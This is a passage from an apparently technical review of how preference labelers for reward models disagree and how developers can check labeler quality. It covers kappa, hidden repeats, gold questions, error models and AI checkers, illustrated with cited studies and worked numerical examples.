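Even a low error rate produces a lot of disagreement. Suppose every pair has a better response and each of four labelers picks it 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. All four will agree on only 66 percent of the pairs, and a developer could easily mistake the disagreements on the other 34 percent for differences of opinion.

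Standard reward models also treat disagreement as error. They give each response one score that applies to everybody and treat choices of the lower-scored response as random. Collecting more labels corrects for these choices if they are random, but if they come from a minority with different tastes, it only makes it more certain that the majority will outvote them.

### What labelers disagree about

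Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose unfiltered kappas were 0.27 and 0.39. They call a pair diverging if labelers disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, where labelers scored each response separately, a one-point gap counts as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

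They sorted the causes into ten categories. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
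| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements they examined come from individual preferences, not labeler error. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the first response was 356 words long while the second was 53. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server, and one response described such a server while the other imitated its command line. Careful people might disagree about which response is better in either pair.

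The table is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the researchers identified the causes by examining the pairs. Two responses to the same prompt almost always differ in length or layout, so even a labeler who clicked at random would produce disagreements on pairs that differ in these ways. It would help to know how often the same differences occur in pairs on which everyone agreed. None of the ten categories is for inattention. The last one covers flaws in the responses, such as invented facts, which some labelers may have missed and others considered minor. Classifying the causes was also partly a matter of judgment. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, just below the 0.6 that some buyers expect from vendors.

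Pairs in which labelers strongly preferred opposite responses are more convincing evidence of real disagreement. They make up 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2. An unsure labeler can choose a weaker grade, so indecision is a less likely explanation for these pairs, although a careless labeler can still choose the strongest grade.

### How an agreement score treats a minority

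If disagreement comes from taste, a labeler can get a low agreement score for holding an unpopular opinion. Suppose a large workforce compares pairs of equally good responses that differ only in length. Eighty percent of the labelers always prefer the shorter response, and the rest always prefer the longer one. The developer randomizes the order of the responses, so chance agreement is one half.

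| Labeler | Matches with a random colleague | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers shorter responses | 80% | 0.60 |
| Prefers longer responses | 20% | −0.60 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.00 |

A developer who removes the labelers with the lowest kappas will remove everyone who prefers longer responses before removing anyone who chooses at random. Kappa among the remaining labelers with consistent preferences will then be 1, and the reward model's training data will contain no evidence that some people want more detail.

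This is the best argument against treating agreement as a quality score on subjective tasks. It is much weaker on questions of fact, where a labeler who keeps disagreeing with the others is probably wrong. A developer may have good reason to favor the majority, since a chatbot has to give each user some answer, but that is a product decision the developer can make after collecting the labels. A developer who removes the minority from the workforce makes the same decision earlier and has no record of what those people preferred.

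Later stages can also hide disagreement among labelers. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge compare the responses in MultiPref, it named a winner in 74 percent of the pairs where labelers' preferences diverged and 73 percent of the pairs where they agreed on a preference.

### Disagreement between and within groups

If a minority's labels differ because of background or politics, removing them could exclude the views of a recognizable group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sap and colleagues, who found that labelers' beliefs and identities influenced which texts they considered toxic.

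For Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each scored five responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety filtering. Men rated them 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 percent more than white participants. (These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds and not average scores.)

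Such differences matter for hiring. If a developer recruits mostly men, the data will understate how toxic women find the responses.

But people within each group also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. It was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants. If gender, politics or ethnicity explained most of the disagreement, people within each group would have agreed much more. The remaining disagreement could come from individual taste, carelessness or the lack of a settled opinion, and alpha can't separate these causes.

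Ali and colleagues also trained models on these ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than using the majority rating for each response. This favors preserving disagreement, but some of the advantage may have come from training on about three times as many labels (5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses).

People may also disagree when they are forced to choose between answers they all consider acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer depending on what the user means. A labeler who accepts both still has to pick one, and a colleague with the same opinion may pick the other.

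Chua and colleagues avoided this by letting people accept or reject each response separately. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each response. On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), a majority of judges accepted at least two of the responses, which a label naming a single winner would hide.

However, the 79 percent figure is weak evidence of why people approved. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 percent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority approval. The short written reason that accompanied each rating is better evidence that people were exercising judgment. According to Chua and colleagues, some of these reasons reflected coherent local, practical or cultural considerations.

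### Labels without a stable preference

Both readings so far assume that labelers have preferences and either report them badly or prefer different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question that assumption. They draw on survey research, particularly Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

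People can also form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists have found that some people choose one option over another but rate the other higher, and that people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent mortality rate. A label produced this way contains some information, but a different wording might have produced the opposite label. Ghafouri and colleagues expect labelers to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and worry mainly about ambiguous or value-laden comparisons.

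Ghafouri and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets with scores on roughly a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the texts were in meaning, and counted a person as inconsistent if that person gave two similar items scores at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
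|---|---|---|
| Required similarity (1 = same) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

Neither percentage measures how often people contradicted themselves about the same thing. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the person scored two different responses, which may have deserved different scores. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a robustness check that used a much larger pool of PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9 percent were inconsistent.

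The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues consider one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, a prompt asking what personal details a school records about its students averaged a harm score of 51, while one asking how it records grades averaged 28. The other three pairs are a better test because one of the researchers judged them equivalent. On these, 29 percent of people gave scores more than 15 points apart, and 17 percent more than 30. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

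### The 44 repeated ratings

The most direct evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same offer of help in reply to "Hello". An accurate answer about geocaching received 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

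The sample is small and contains only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes and treat this as support for their categories. But they considered the type of content when classifying each case, so the pattern is partly a product of the method.

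A person's scores can also vary while their choices stay the same. Someone who gives a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply both times. Repeated comparisons are therefore more relevant to preference labels than repeated scores. The small study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used repeated comparisons, and people often reversed their choice on pairs they had first labeled "slightly better".

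### Filtering the inconsistent labelers

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens to harm labels when a developer keeps only the more consistent half of the labelers. By their account, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of the prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. (Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that amount.)

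The researchers measured each person's consistency without using repeated items. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of a person's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's scores. A person whose scores varied as much within themes as in the random sets counted as inconsistent.

An inconsistent labeler may be answering at random, but may also be judging each prompt on its severity. Someone who considers every prompt about self-harm equally dangerous would look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for instructions. Filtering out inconsistent labelers may therefore remove people who judge harm differently, as defenders of minority tastes fear.

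The 18.6 percent is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Removing half the labelers at random would flip some verdicts near the dividing line, and the developer would need to know how many before blaming inconsistency. In a simulation in the paper's appendix, which repeatedly drew five labelers at a time, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half took part and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but the appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts.

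### Objections to the no-preference reading

Inattention could also explain the labelers' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and type of content. This is a reasonable answer for the reactor prompts, where one wording scored an average of 15 points higher than the other. It is less convincing for the greeting, which a distracted person could easily score 10, 50 and 100. The cause still matters because more time or better pay might help a distracted labeler, but neither will give someone a preference between two equally suitable greetings.

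Another objection is that a better statistical model could handle the problem, for example by estimating how noisy each labeler is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that a label with no information should be discarded, while one that depends on wording may still be useful if the wording is held constant. They add that the inconsistent labelers leaned toward lower harm scores, so their errors wouldn't cancel out. The first argument is sound, but the second depends on the measure of inconsistency described above, which may have selected people with a different standard.

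They also argue that checking for stable preferences would not cost too much, because repeating even a small share of the items is informative. But they concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or whether filtering on consistency produces better reward models.

### Three workforces with the same kappa

A single kappa value can't show which reading is right. Suppose three large workforces label the same preference pairs. In half the pairs, one response contains a factual error, and in the other half, both are correct and differ only in length. The instructions ask for the correct response or, if both are correct, the shorter one.

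- **Mistakes:** the labelers all try to follow the instructions and succeed about 85 percent of the time on both kinds of pair.
- **Opposite tastes:** everyone catches the factual errors, but on the other pairs half the labelers always choose the shorter response and half always choose the longer one.
- **No preference:** everyone catches the factual errors and flips a coin on the other pairs.

| | Mistakes | Opposite tastes | No preference |
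|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Kappa, all pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kappa, factual pairs | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kappa, length pairs | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same choice when a length pair is repeated | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Kappa between two particular labelers | 0.50 | 1.00 or 0.00 | 0.50 |

If labelers are evenly split between opposite tastes in length, two chosen at random agree on every factual pair. They share the same taste half the time, so on average they agree on half the length pairs, which makes overall agreement 75 percent. Two labelers who flip coins on the length pairs also agree on half of them. Kappa is 0.50 in both cases, and a larger overlap set would make the estimate more precise but still not tell the developer which workforce it had.

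Separate kappas for the two kinds of pair identify the workforce that makes mistakes, but they don't distinguish the other two. The developer can do that by showing people the same pairs again. Someone who flips coins has only about one chance in 1,000 of repeating all ten choices on ten length pairs, so a few repeated items per person can reveal a firm taste. The developer could also compare labelers with one another. Labelers with opposite tastes form two clusters with perfect agreement inside each, while labelers who flip coins form none. This comparison needs no repeated items, but the labelers must have enough pairs in common. In Ali and colleagues' study, each person scored only five responses, too few to find such clusters.

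Real workforces will include labelers with firm tastes and labelers without them, and the same labeler may have firm tastes on some topics and none on others. Repeating pairs also can't distinguish a labeler who always picks the longer response to save time from one who values detail, because both will be equally consistent. To tell them apart, the developer could add pairs in which the longer response only repeats itself, since someone who wants detail has no reason to prefer padding.

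Ghafouri and colleagues point out that labelers may also disagree because they interpret the same word differently, which repeated items would not reveal. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will be consistent, so they will appear to have opposite values. If the developer asks them which response is more informative and, separately, which is more supportive, they may agree on both. The developer can then state in the instructions which quality should count for more and see whether the disagreement disappears.

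## Checks that do not rely on agreement between labelers

Developers can also compare a labeler's choices with an expert's labels, the labeler's own earlier labels, or answers fixed in advance. Most of these comparisons require extra labels, and a few dozen are seldom enough to judge one person.

### Expert inspection

Liu and colleagues calculated how many of a person's labels an expert inspector has to check to tell careful labelers from careless ones. Their test distinguishes between two levels of effort, defined as the share of pairs a labeler judges with care. They scored it by adding the rate at which it passes careless labelers to the rate at which it fails careful ones. They also gave the inspector an unrealistic advantage by assuming the inspector knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response, and they used preference models to supply those shares.

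Even so, on three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, including PKU and HelpSteer, an inspector needed 100 to 500 labels from each person to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The inspector needed far fewer on Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. If each labeler produces 1,000 labels a week, as Liu and colleagues assume, a weekly check would cover between a tenth and half of all the labels, which they consider infeasible. A developer with the budget for that could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, but the experts' labels would also need checking.

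A real inspector knows only their own preference. If *p* is the probability that a careful labeler prefers the first response, and *q* is the same probability for the expert, then

probability of a match = 1/2 + *c* × effort / 2

where *c* is the average of 4 × (*p* − 1/2) × (*q* − 1/2) over all pairs. With *p* and *q* both at 0.80, *c* is 0.36, and a labeler with an effort of 0.95 will match the expert on 67 percent of pairs. With an effort of 0.80, the figure is 64 percent, so the inspector has to detect a difference of less than three points.

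The formula also accounts for differences in taste. If the expert leans the other way on a fifth of the pairs, *c* drops to 0.22, and the labeler with an effort of 0.95 matches the expert on only 60 percent. An inspector who still assumes that *c* is 0.36 will conclude that the labeler guesses on more than 40 percent of the pairs.

Inspecting a labeler's work is much better than counting matches for finding out what the labeler is doing wrong. In *Auto-Features*, for example, reading the work revealed a misunderstanding of the task. An expert who reads 20 labels and asks for the reasons behind them may learn more than one who only counts matches on 200.

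### Hidden repeats

Liu and colleagues propose measuring each labeler's self-consistency on unmarked repeats instead. In their model, someone who guessed will repeat the choice half the time. Someone who judged the pair carefully will repeat it with probability 1 − δ/2, where the Greek letter delta (δ) measures how changeable careful judgments are. Therefore

probability of the same choice = 1/2 + effort × (1 − δ) / 2

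This has the same form as the formula for experts, with 1 − δ in place of *c*. If careful people give the same answer on a repeat 95 percent of the time, δ is 0.1 and 1 − δ is 0.9, whereas *c* was 0.36 for the expert in the example. The match rate is therefore two and a half times as sensitive to effort, and the check needs far fewer labels. Repeats also require no expert time, and a person with unusual tastes passes as easily as anyone else.

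The advantage depends on δ being small. If people had no lasting preferences and decided afresh each time, a careful labeler facing a pair with *p* at 0.80 would repeat the choice only 68 percent of the time (0.80² + 0.20²). Then 1 − δ would be 0.36, equal to *c*, and the advantage would disappear. If the people in the small study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were fully attentive, δ was about 0.5 for pairs they had first labeled "much better" and 0.8 for pairs first labeled "slightly better".

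Liu and colleagues also use one δ for every pair, although careful people are probably less consistent on close pairs. Suppose δ is 0.1 on clear pairs and 0.5 on close ones. A labeler with an effort of 0.95 whose repeated pairs are all close will match on 74 percent of them, and a manager who assumes a δ of 0.1 will estimate their effort at 0.53. Giving everyone the same repeated pairs makes comparisons between labelers fair, even if nobody knows δ.

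Another assumption is that a labeler who judged a pair carefully the first time is also attentive the second time. If attention on the two occasions is independent, the labeler has to be careful both times, so the formula should use the square of effort. A labeler whose effort is 0.80 would otherwise appear to have an effort of 0.64, a serious difference if pay depends on the estimate.

Repeats can also make labelers look more consistent than they are, because people who recognize a repeat can choose the answer they remember giving. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts scored an AI assistant's answers to 35 questions, five of which were repeats. The experts gave a repeat the same score as before 82 percent of the time, for a weighted kappa of 0.69, but a repeat is easy to recognize among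 so few questions.

Labelers who use a consistent shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response, can also pass a check based on repeated comparisons. If careful labelers repeat their earlier choices 95 percent of the time, a perfect record is a little suspicious. The developer can easily catch labelers who always click on response A by swapping the two responses on the repeat, because they will then contradict every earlier choice.

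Repeats can't reveal a consistent misreading of the instructions either. When experts scored whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope, the number of answers each marked "Below Target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30, which Granqvist and colleagues attribute to different interpretations of the scoring guide. An expert who always applied the same odd interpretation would have been perfectly self-consistent.

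### Repeats as a test for drift

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the two people who judged whether uses of a phrase were annoying also checked their own judgments for drift. In each of their two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One person gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other did so for 67.

For drift, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Someone who was becoming easier to annoy should have changed more labels to "annoying" than away from it. The first person changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. Neither result is evidence of drift, but with so few changes the test could hardly have detected it. Seven changes would have been statistically significant only if all seven had gone the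 same way, and two changes could not have been significant in any case.

The repeats also did not detect the largest change in the study, the second person's higher rate of "annoying" labels in the second batch. Each repeat was in the same batch as its original, so it could only reveal drift within that batch. To detect drift between March and June, a developer has to repeat March's pairs in June.

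For preference pairs, the developer could count how many of the changed choices switched to the longer response. If most labelers switched that way, this would be evidence of shared drift. The method works only for labelers still on the project in June.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with an answer fixed in advance, mixed in with the other items and not marked as a check. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team that proposed self-consistency monitoring, studies how to choose gold questions for preference labelers and how to base pay on their answers. The researchers argue that a good gold question needs a nearly certain answer, since otherwise a wrong answer may be an honest opinion, and that it should look like the other items so that labelers don't treat it differently.

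Their method uses an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer the first response in each pair. The developer selects the pairs whose estimates are farthest from one half, where the model is most certain, and has experts remove any doubtful cases. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the existing label for more than 90 percent of the pairs in its most certain tenth.

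Selecting gold questions by the reward model's confidence can import the model's biases. If the model gives longer responses higher scores, the longer response will be the marked answer in many of the high-confidence pairs, and a labeler who always chooses the longer response will pass. The developer should therefore include gold questions on which the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.

The team tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right. The gold questions looked like all the others for 45 people, while for the other 45 the same two questions included an instruction such as "please select Response 2 to get the bonus."

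| Gold questions | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Accuracy here means the share of the seven other pairs on which a person chose the response preferred in the original dataset. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the unmarked questions separate good labelers from bad ones better. The result is in the direction they predicted, but a four-point advantage could easily be chance with so few people and only seven pairs each. The seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment gives no evidence about matters of taste. Since everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment also can't show whether paying by gold questions makes people more careful.

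Two questions are too few to judge anybody. A person who guesses on everything will pass both a quarter of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will pass 81 percent of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred, partly because labelers can game a small set. The table compares the number of labels each method needs to distinguish an effort of 0.95 from one of 0.80, with about a 10 percent chance of error either way:

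| Check | Matches at effort 0.95 | Matches at effort 0.80 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own choices, *p* and *q* at 0.80 | 67% | 64% | About 2,000 |
| Hidden repeats, δ at 0.1 | 93% | 86% | About 130 |
| Gold questions with certain answers | 97.5% | 90% | About 65 |

Expert inspection needs more labels here than in Liu and colleagues' calculation because this expert doesn't know what other people would choose and both labelers are fairly careful. Gold questions need the fewest labels because every careful person gives the same answer. But they measure effort only on clear pairs, so a labeler who guesses on difficult pairs will still do well on them.

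### Paying by the score

A bonus with a fixed pass mark gives labelers a reason to do just enough to pass. If someone's effort is well above the mark, adding gold questions soon makes a pass almost certain, so they can ease off and still collect the bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that effort therefore moves toward the pass mark, where the outcome is uncertain again. The developer can adjust the mark and the bonus to get the desired effort, but the remaining uncertainty shrinks only slightly faster than the inverse square root of the number of questions. It would shrink exponentially if labelers didn't react.

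Paying labelers in proportion to the score avoids some of this loss. In their paper on monitoring, Liu and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the developer sees effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checked labels cuts the developer's shortfall from that ideal to about a quarter of its previous size under proportional pay, and to a little under half with a single pass mark. These results assume large samples of checked labels and labelers who calculate their own advantage, and neither team member's experiment tested them on a real workforce.

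### Lapses between checks

Occasional test items can also miss a short lapse. The CIFAR-10H dataset contains human labels for 10,000 small photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a cat or a truck. Each of the 2,571 crowdworkers labeled 200 photographs, with ten attention checks mixed in. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 photographs with their accuracy on the second 100.

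Eighteen people lost more than ten percentage points, and nine of them had passed at least 75 percent of the attention checks, the dataset's threshold. One person's accuracy fell to about 15 percent around the middle of the session and then recovered, yet they passed nine of the ten checks. With ten checks in 200 photographs, a lapse of 20 photographs will contain about one check.

Other people remained accurate on the same photographs, so the photographs hadn't become harder. Less than 1 percent of the workforce had drops this large, and chance alone would have produced about two of them if everyone had been equally accurate. Mou and colleagues could find these drops only because every photograph has a known answer. For preference pairs, a developer would have to use more frequent gold questions or look for other signs of a lapse, such as a sudden change in speed.

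### Estimating errors from everyone's labels

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene described a way to estimate each labeler's error rates without an answer key. The analyst first treats the majority label for each item as correct and calculates how often each labeler departs from it. The analyst then re-estimates the correct labels, giving more weight to labelers with low error rates, and uses the new labels to recalculate those rates. The analyst repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

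A small case shows how this goes beyond kappa. Suppose each preference pair has a better response, labelers make mistakes independently, and the developer randomizes the order of the responses. Then kappa between two labelers depends on their accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂:

kappa = (2*a*₁ − 1) × (2*a*₂ − 1)

One kappa isn't enough to calculate two labelers' accuracies, but three labelers provide three kappas, which are enough to calculate the accuracy of each. Suppose labeler 1 has a kappa of 0.54 with each of the other two, who have a kappa of 0.36 with each other. Multiplying labeler 1's two kappas and dividing by the third gives 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36 = 0.81. The square root is 0.9, so labeler 1 is right 95 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for each of the other two.

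The full method also handles unbalanced labels, such as harm flags, by estimating separately how often each person misses harmful responses and how often they flag harmless ones. Later versions add features that suit preference data. Whitehill and colleagues (2009) gave each item its own difficulty, so that a disagreement on a hard item counts less against its labelers. Chen and colleagues (2013) adapted the approach to comparisons between two options. All of these models need many items labeled by more than one person, preferably by at least three.

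Estimates of labeler accuracy based on agreement fail when labelers share their errors. Suppose labelers A and B always choose the longer response, which is better in 70 percent of pairs, while labeler C is right 95 percent of the time, whatever the length. A and B have a kappa of 1 with each other and 0.36 with C. The estimated accuracy is then 100 percent for A and B and 68 percent for C, because the calculation treats the longer response as the correct one. More labels would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

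A minority preference causes a similar problem because the basic model assumes one correct answer per pair. In the earlier example of a workforce split 80 to 20 over length, the model will treat the minority as always wrong, reverse their labels, and count them as further evidence for the shorter response. An analyst can allow for groups with different preferences, but the model still can't distinguish a taste for detail from a habit of skimming.

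Gold questions, which have known answers, can help with both problems. Even a modest set would show that A and B are right only 70 percent of the time, if it includes enough pairs in which the shorter response is better.

### AI models as checkers

An AI model can judge every pair of responses at little cost, so a developer can flag labels that contradict the model's confident predictions and have a person review them. The model may be a reward model trained on earlier labels or a chatbot given the labelers' instructions. A labeler who guesses will have an unusually high share of their labels flagged.

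A single flag is weak evidence, though. Suppose the model is wrong on 5 percent of the clear pairs and a labeler with an effort of 0.95 is wrong on 2.5 percent. If their mistakes are independent, about 7 percent of the labels will be flagged, and two-thirds of those flags will be the model's mistakes. For a labeler with an effort of 0.80, the flag rate is about 14 percent. The difference in rates helps decide whose work to read, but automatically deleting flagged labels would mostly remove good ones from the careful labeler's work.

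AI models tend to be consistent, which can make them look more trustworthy than they are. When Granqvist and colleagues ran AI judges three times on the same answers, two of the four models had kappas above 0.9 between runs. Different models can also agree with one another more than with people. In the study of the annoying phrase, two AI systems judged whether the writer was declining to make a stronger claim in each of 947 uses. Their kappa with each other was 0.85, but on a sample of 80 uses, their kappas with one of the researchers were only 0.47 and 0.38. The sample deliberately included uses on which the systems disagreed, and the researcher applied a broader definition, so the gap is partly due to the study's design. But giving the systems a broader definition and 30 of the researcher's judgments as examples didn't bring them clearly closer to the researcher on the remaining 50.

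A reward model trained on the workforce's own labels will learn any habit the labelers share and flag the people who don't have it. Training it on labels from before a suspected change avoids this. In either case, the model will flag labelers with minority tastes more often than others and almost never flag those who secretly copy their choices from a similar AI model.

### Time and runs

Labeling software can record when each person made each choice at no extra cost. Two 400-word responses take more than three minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so someone who chooses after ten seconds hasn't read them in full. That person may still have noticed a decisive error in the first line, and a long delay could mean careful thought or a break. In the Setswana project, faster labeling didn't explain the fall in kappa. Timing works best for identifying choices made too fast for the labeler to have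 read both responses.

Long runs of the same choice can reveal someone who clicks on response A without reading, but the threshold for an alarm has to be high. Even with the order randomized, chance will produce a run of 15 or more about once a week in a workforce of 40 people who each label 1,000 pairs a week. A run of 20 or more will occur by chance only about twice a year, so it is a more reasonable threshold. This check will miss labelers who alternate between A and B, click at random, or use a shortcut based on content.

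### Combining the checks

A developer with a limited budget could mix gold questions and swapped repeats into everyone's work and save the experts for labelers whose results look odd. Gold questions provide a reference outside the workforce, and repeats let the developer check the close pairs that gold questions leave out. The table shows what each check can detect and how it affects a labeler whose tastes differ from the majority's.

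| Check | Random labeling | Individual drift | Shared drift | Consistent misreading of instructions | Real difference of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inspection | Yes, with hundreds of labels or more | Large changes only | Yes, if the expert hasn't drifted too | Yes, especially if the expert asks for reasons | May count it as carelessness |
| Hidden repeats | Yes, unless labelers remember their choices | Yes, if the repeats span the change | Yes, if they span the change and the developer checks its direction | No | Accepts it if it is stable |
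| Gold questions | Yes, with several dozen | Yes, if it affects clear pairs | Yes, if the new habit gives wrong answers | Yes, if some questions target the misreading | Accepts it if the answers don't depend on taste |
| Labeler-error models | Yes, with enough overlap | Yes, if fitted separately for each period | No | Only if few labelers share it | Basic versions count a minority taste as error |
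| AI models | Yes, on clear pairs | Yes, if the flag rate changes | Only if the model doesn't share the new habit | Only if the model reads the instructions correctly | Often flags a minority taste |
| Time and runs | Only if it is fast or one-sided | Only if speed or click patterns change | Only if speed or click patterns change | No | Ignores it |

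## What agreement predicts about the reward model

Labels with a higher kappa seem likely to train a better reward model, but this depends on the kind of error causing the disagreement. A reward model learns from many labels at once, so random errors largely cancel out, but systematic errors remain because nothing in the data distinguishes them from preferences.

### Random and systematic errors

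Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used this argument in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* against a common rule in computational linguistics that labels are fit for use once kappa reaches 0.8. They tested the rule in a simulation, where they knew the true labels. Each of 3,000 items had one feature and one of five labels, which the feature predicted more or less strongly. They added errors to the labels to imitate a human coder and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested the network on the other 1,000 twice, once against the labels with errors, which are all a researcher would normally have, and once against the true labels.

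When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the labels with errors. It was mostly unaffected by the errors, even at very low kappas, and some of its apparent mistakes were mistakes in the test labels. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so below a certain kappa the network looked better than it was. That kappa was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly, but it could be above 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

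Overusing a label matters less in preference labeling. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, for training a reward model, errors that depend on a response's position are equivalent to random errors at the same average rate. If the order is randomized, a labeler who picks A on a fifth of the pairs without reading them therefore does no more harm than one who flips a coin on a fifth of them. Habits based on content, such as choosing the longer response, are the dangerous ones. Reidsma and Carletta's coders made errors independently, so more errors meant a lower kappa, but labelers who share a habit can make more errors without lowering kappa.

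The earlier example, in which careful labelers are right 80 percent of the time and the longer response is better in 70 percent of pairs, shows the difference. Suppose the reward model has unlimited labels and learns exactly how often labelers choose each response:

| Labelers | Kappa | Correct labels | Reward model's match with new labels | Pairs the reward model ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
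| Read every pair | 0.36 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Guess on half the pairs | 0.09 | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| Judge half the pairs by length | 0.46 | 75% | 81% | 70% |

Guessing lowers kappa to 0.09, but the better response in every pair still gets most of the labels, so the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Judging by length raises kappa and leaves more labels correct than guessing does. But when the longer response is worse, it gets 60 percent of the labels, so the reward model ranks all of those pairs wrongly. The reward model also matches new labels from the same people slightly better than before, which is the false improvement Reidsma and Carletta warned about.

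Random errors do have a cost, because no developer has unlimited labels. If all pairs are equally clear, the number of labels needed to find out which response most people prefer is roughly proportional to

(1 − kappa) / kappa

By this measure, the guessing labelers in the table would need to supply between five and six times as many labels as the careful ones. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels. The results followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less closely, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

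### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's choices as correct and flipped a controlled share of them. They trained a smaller language model directly on the resulting pairs, then measured how often its responses beat the original model's, according to the large reward model. When fewer than 30 percent of labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45 percent of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time.

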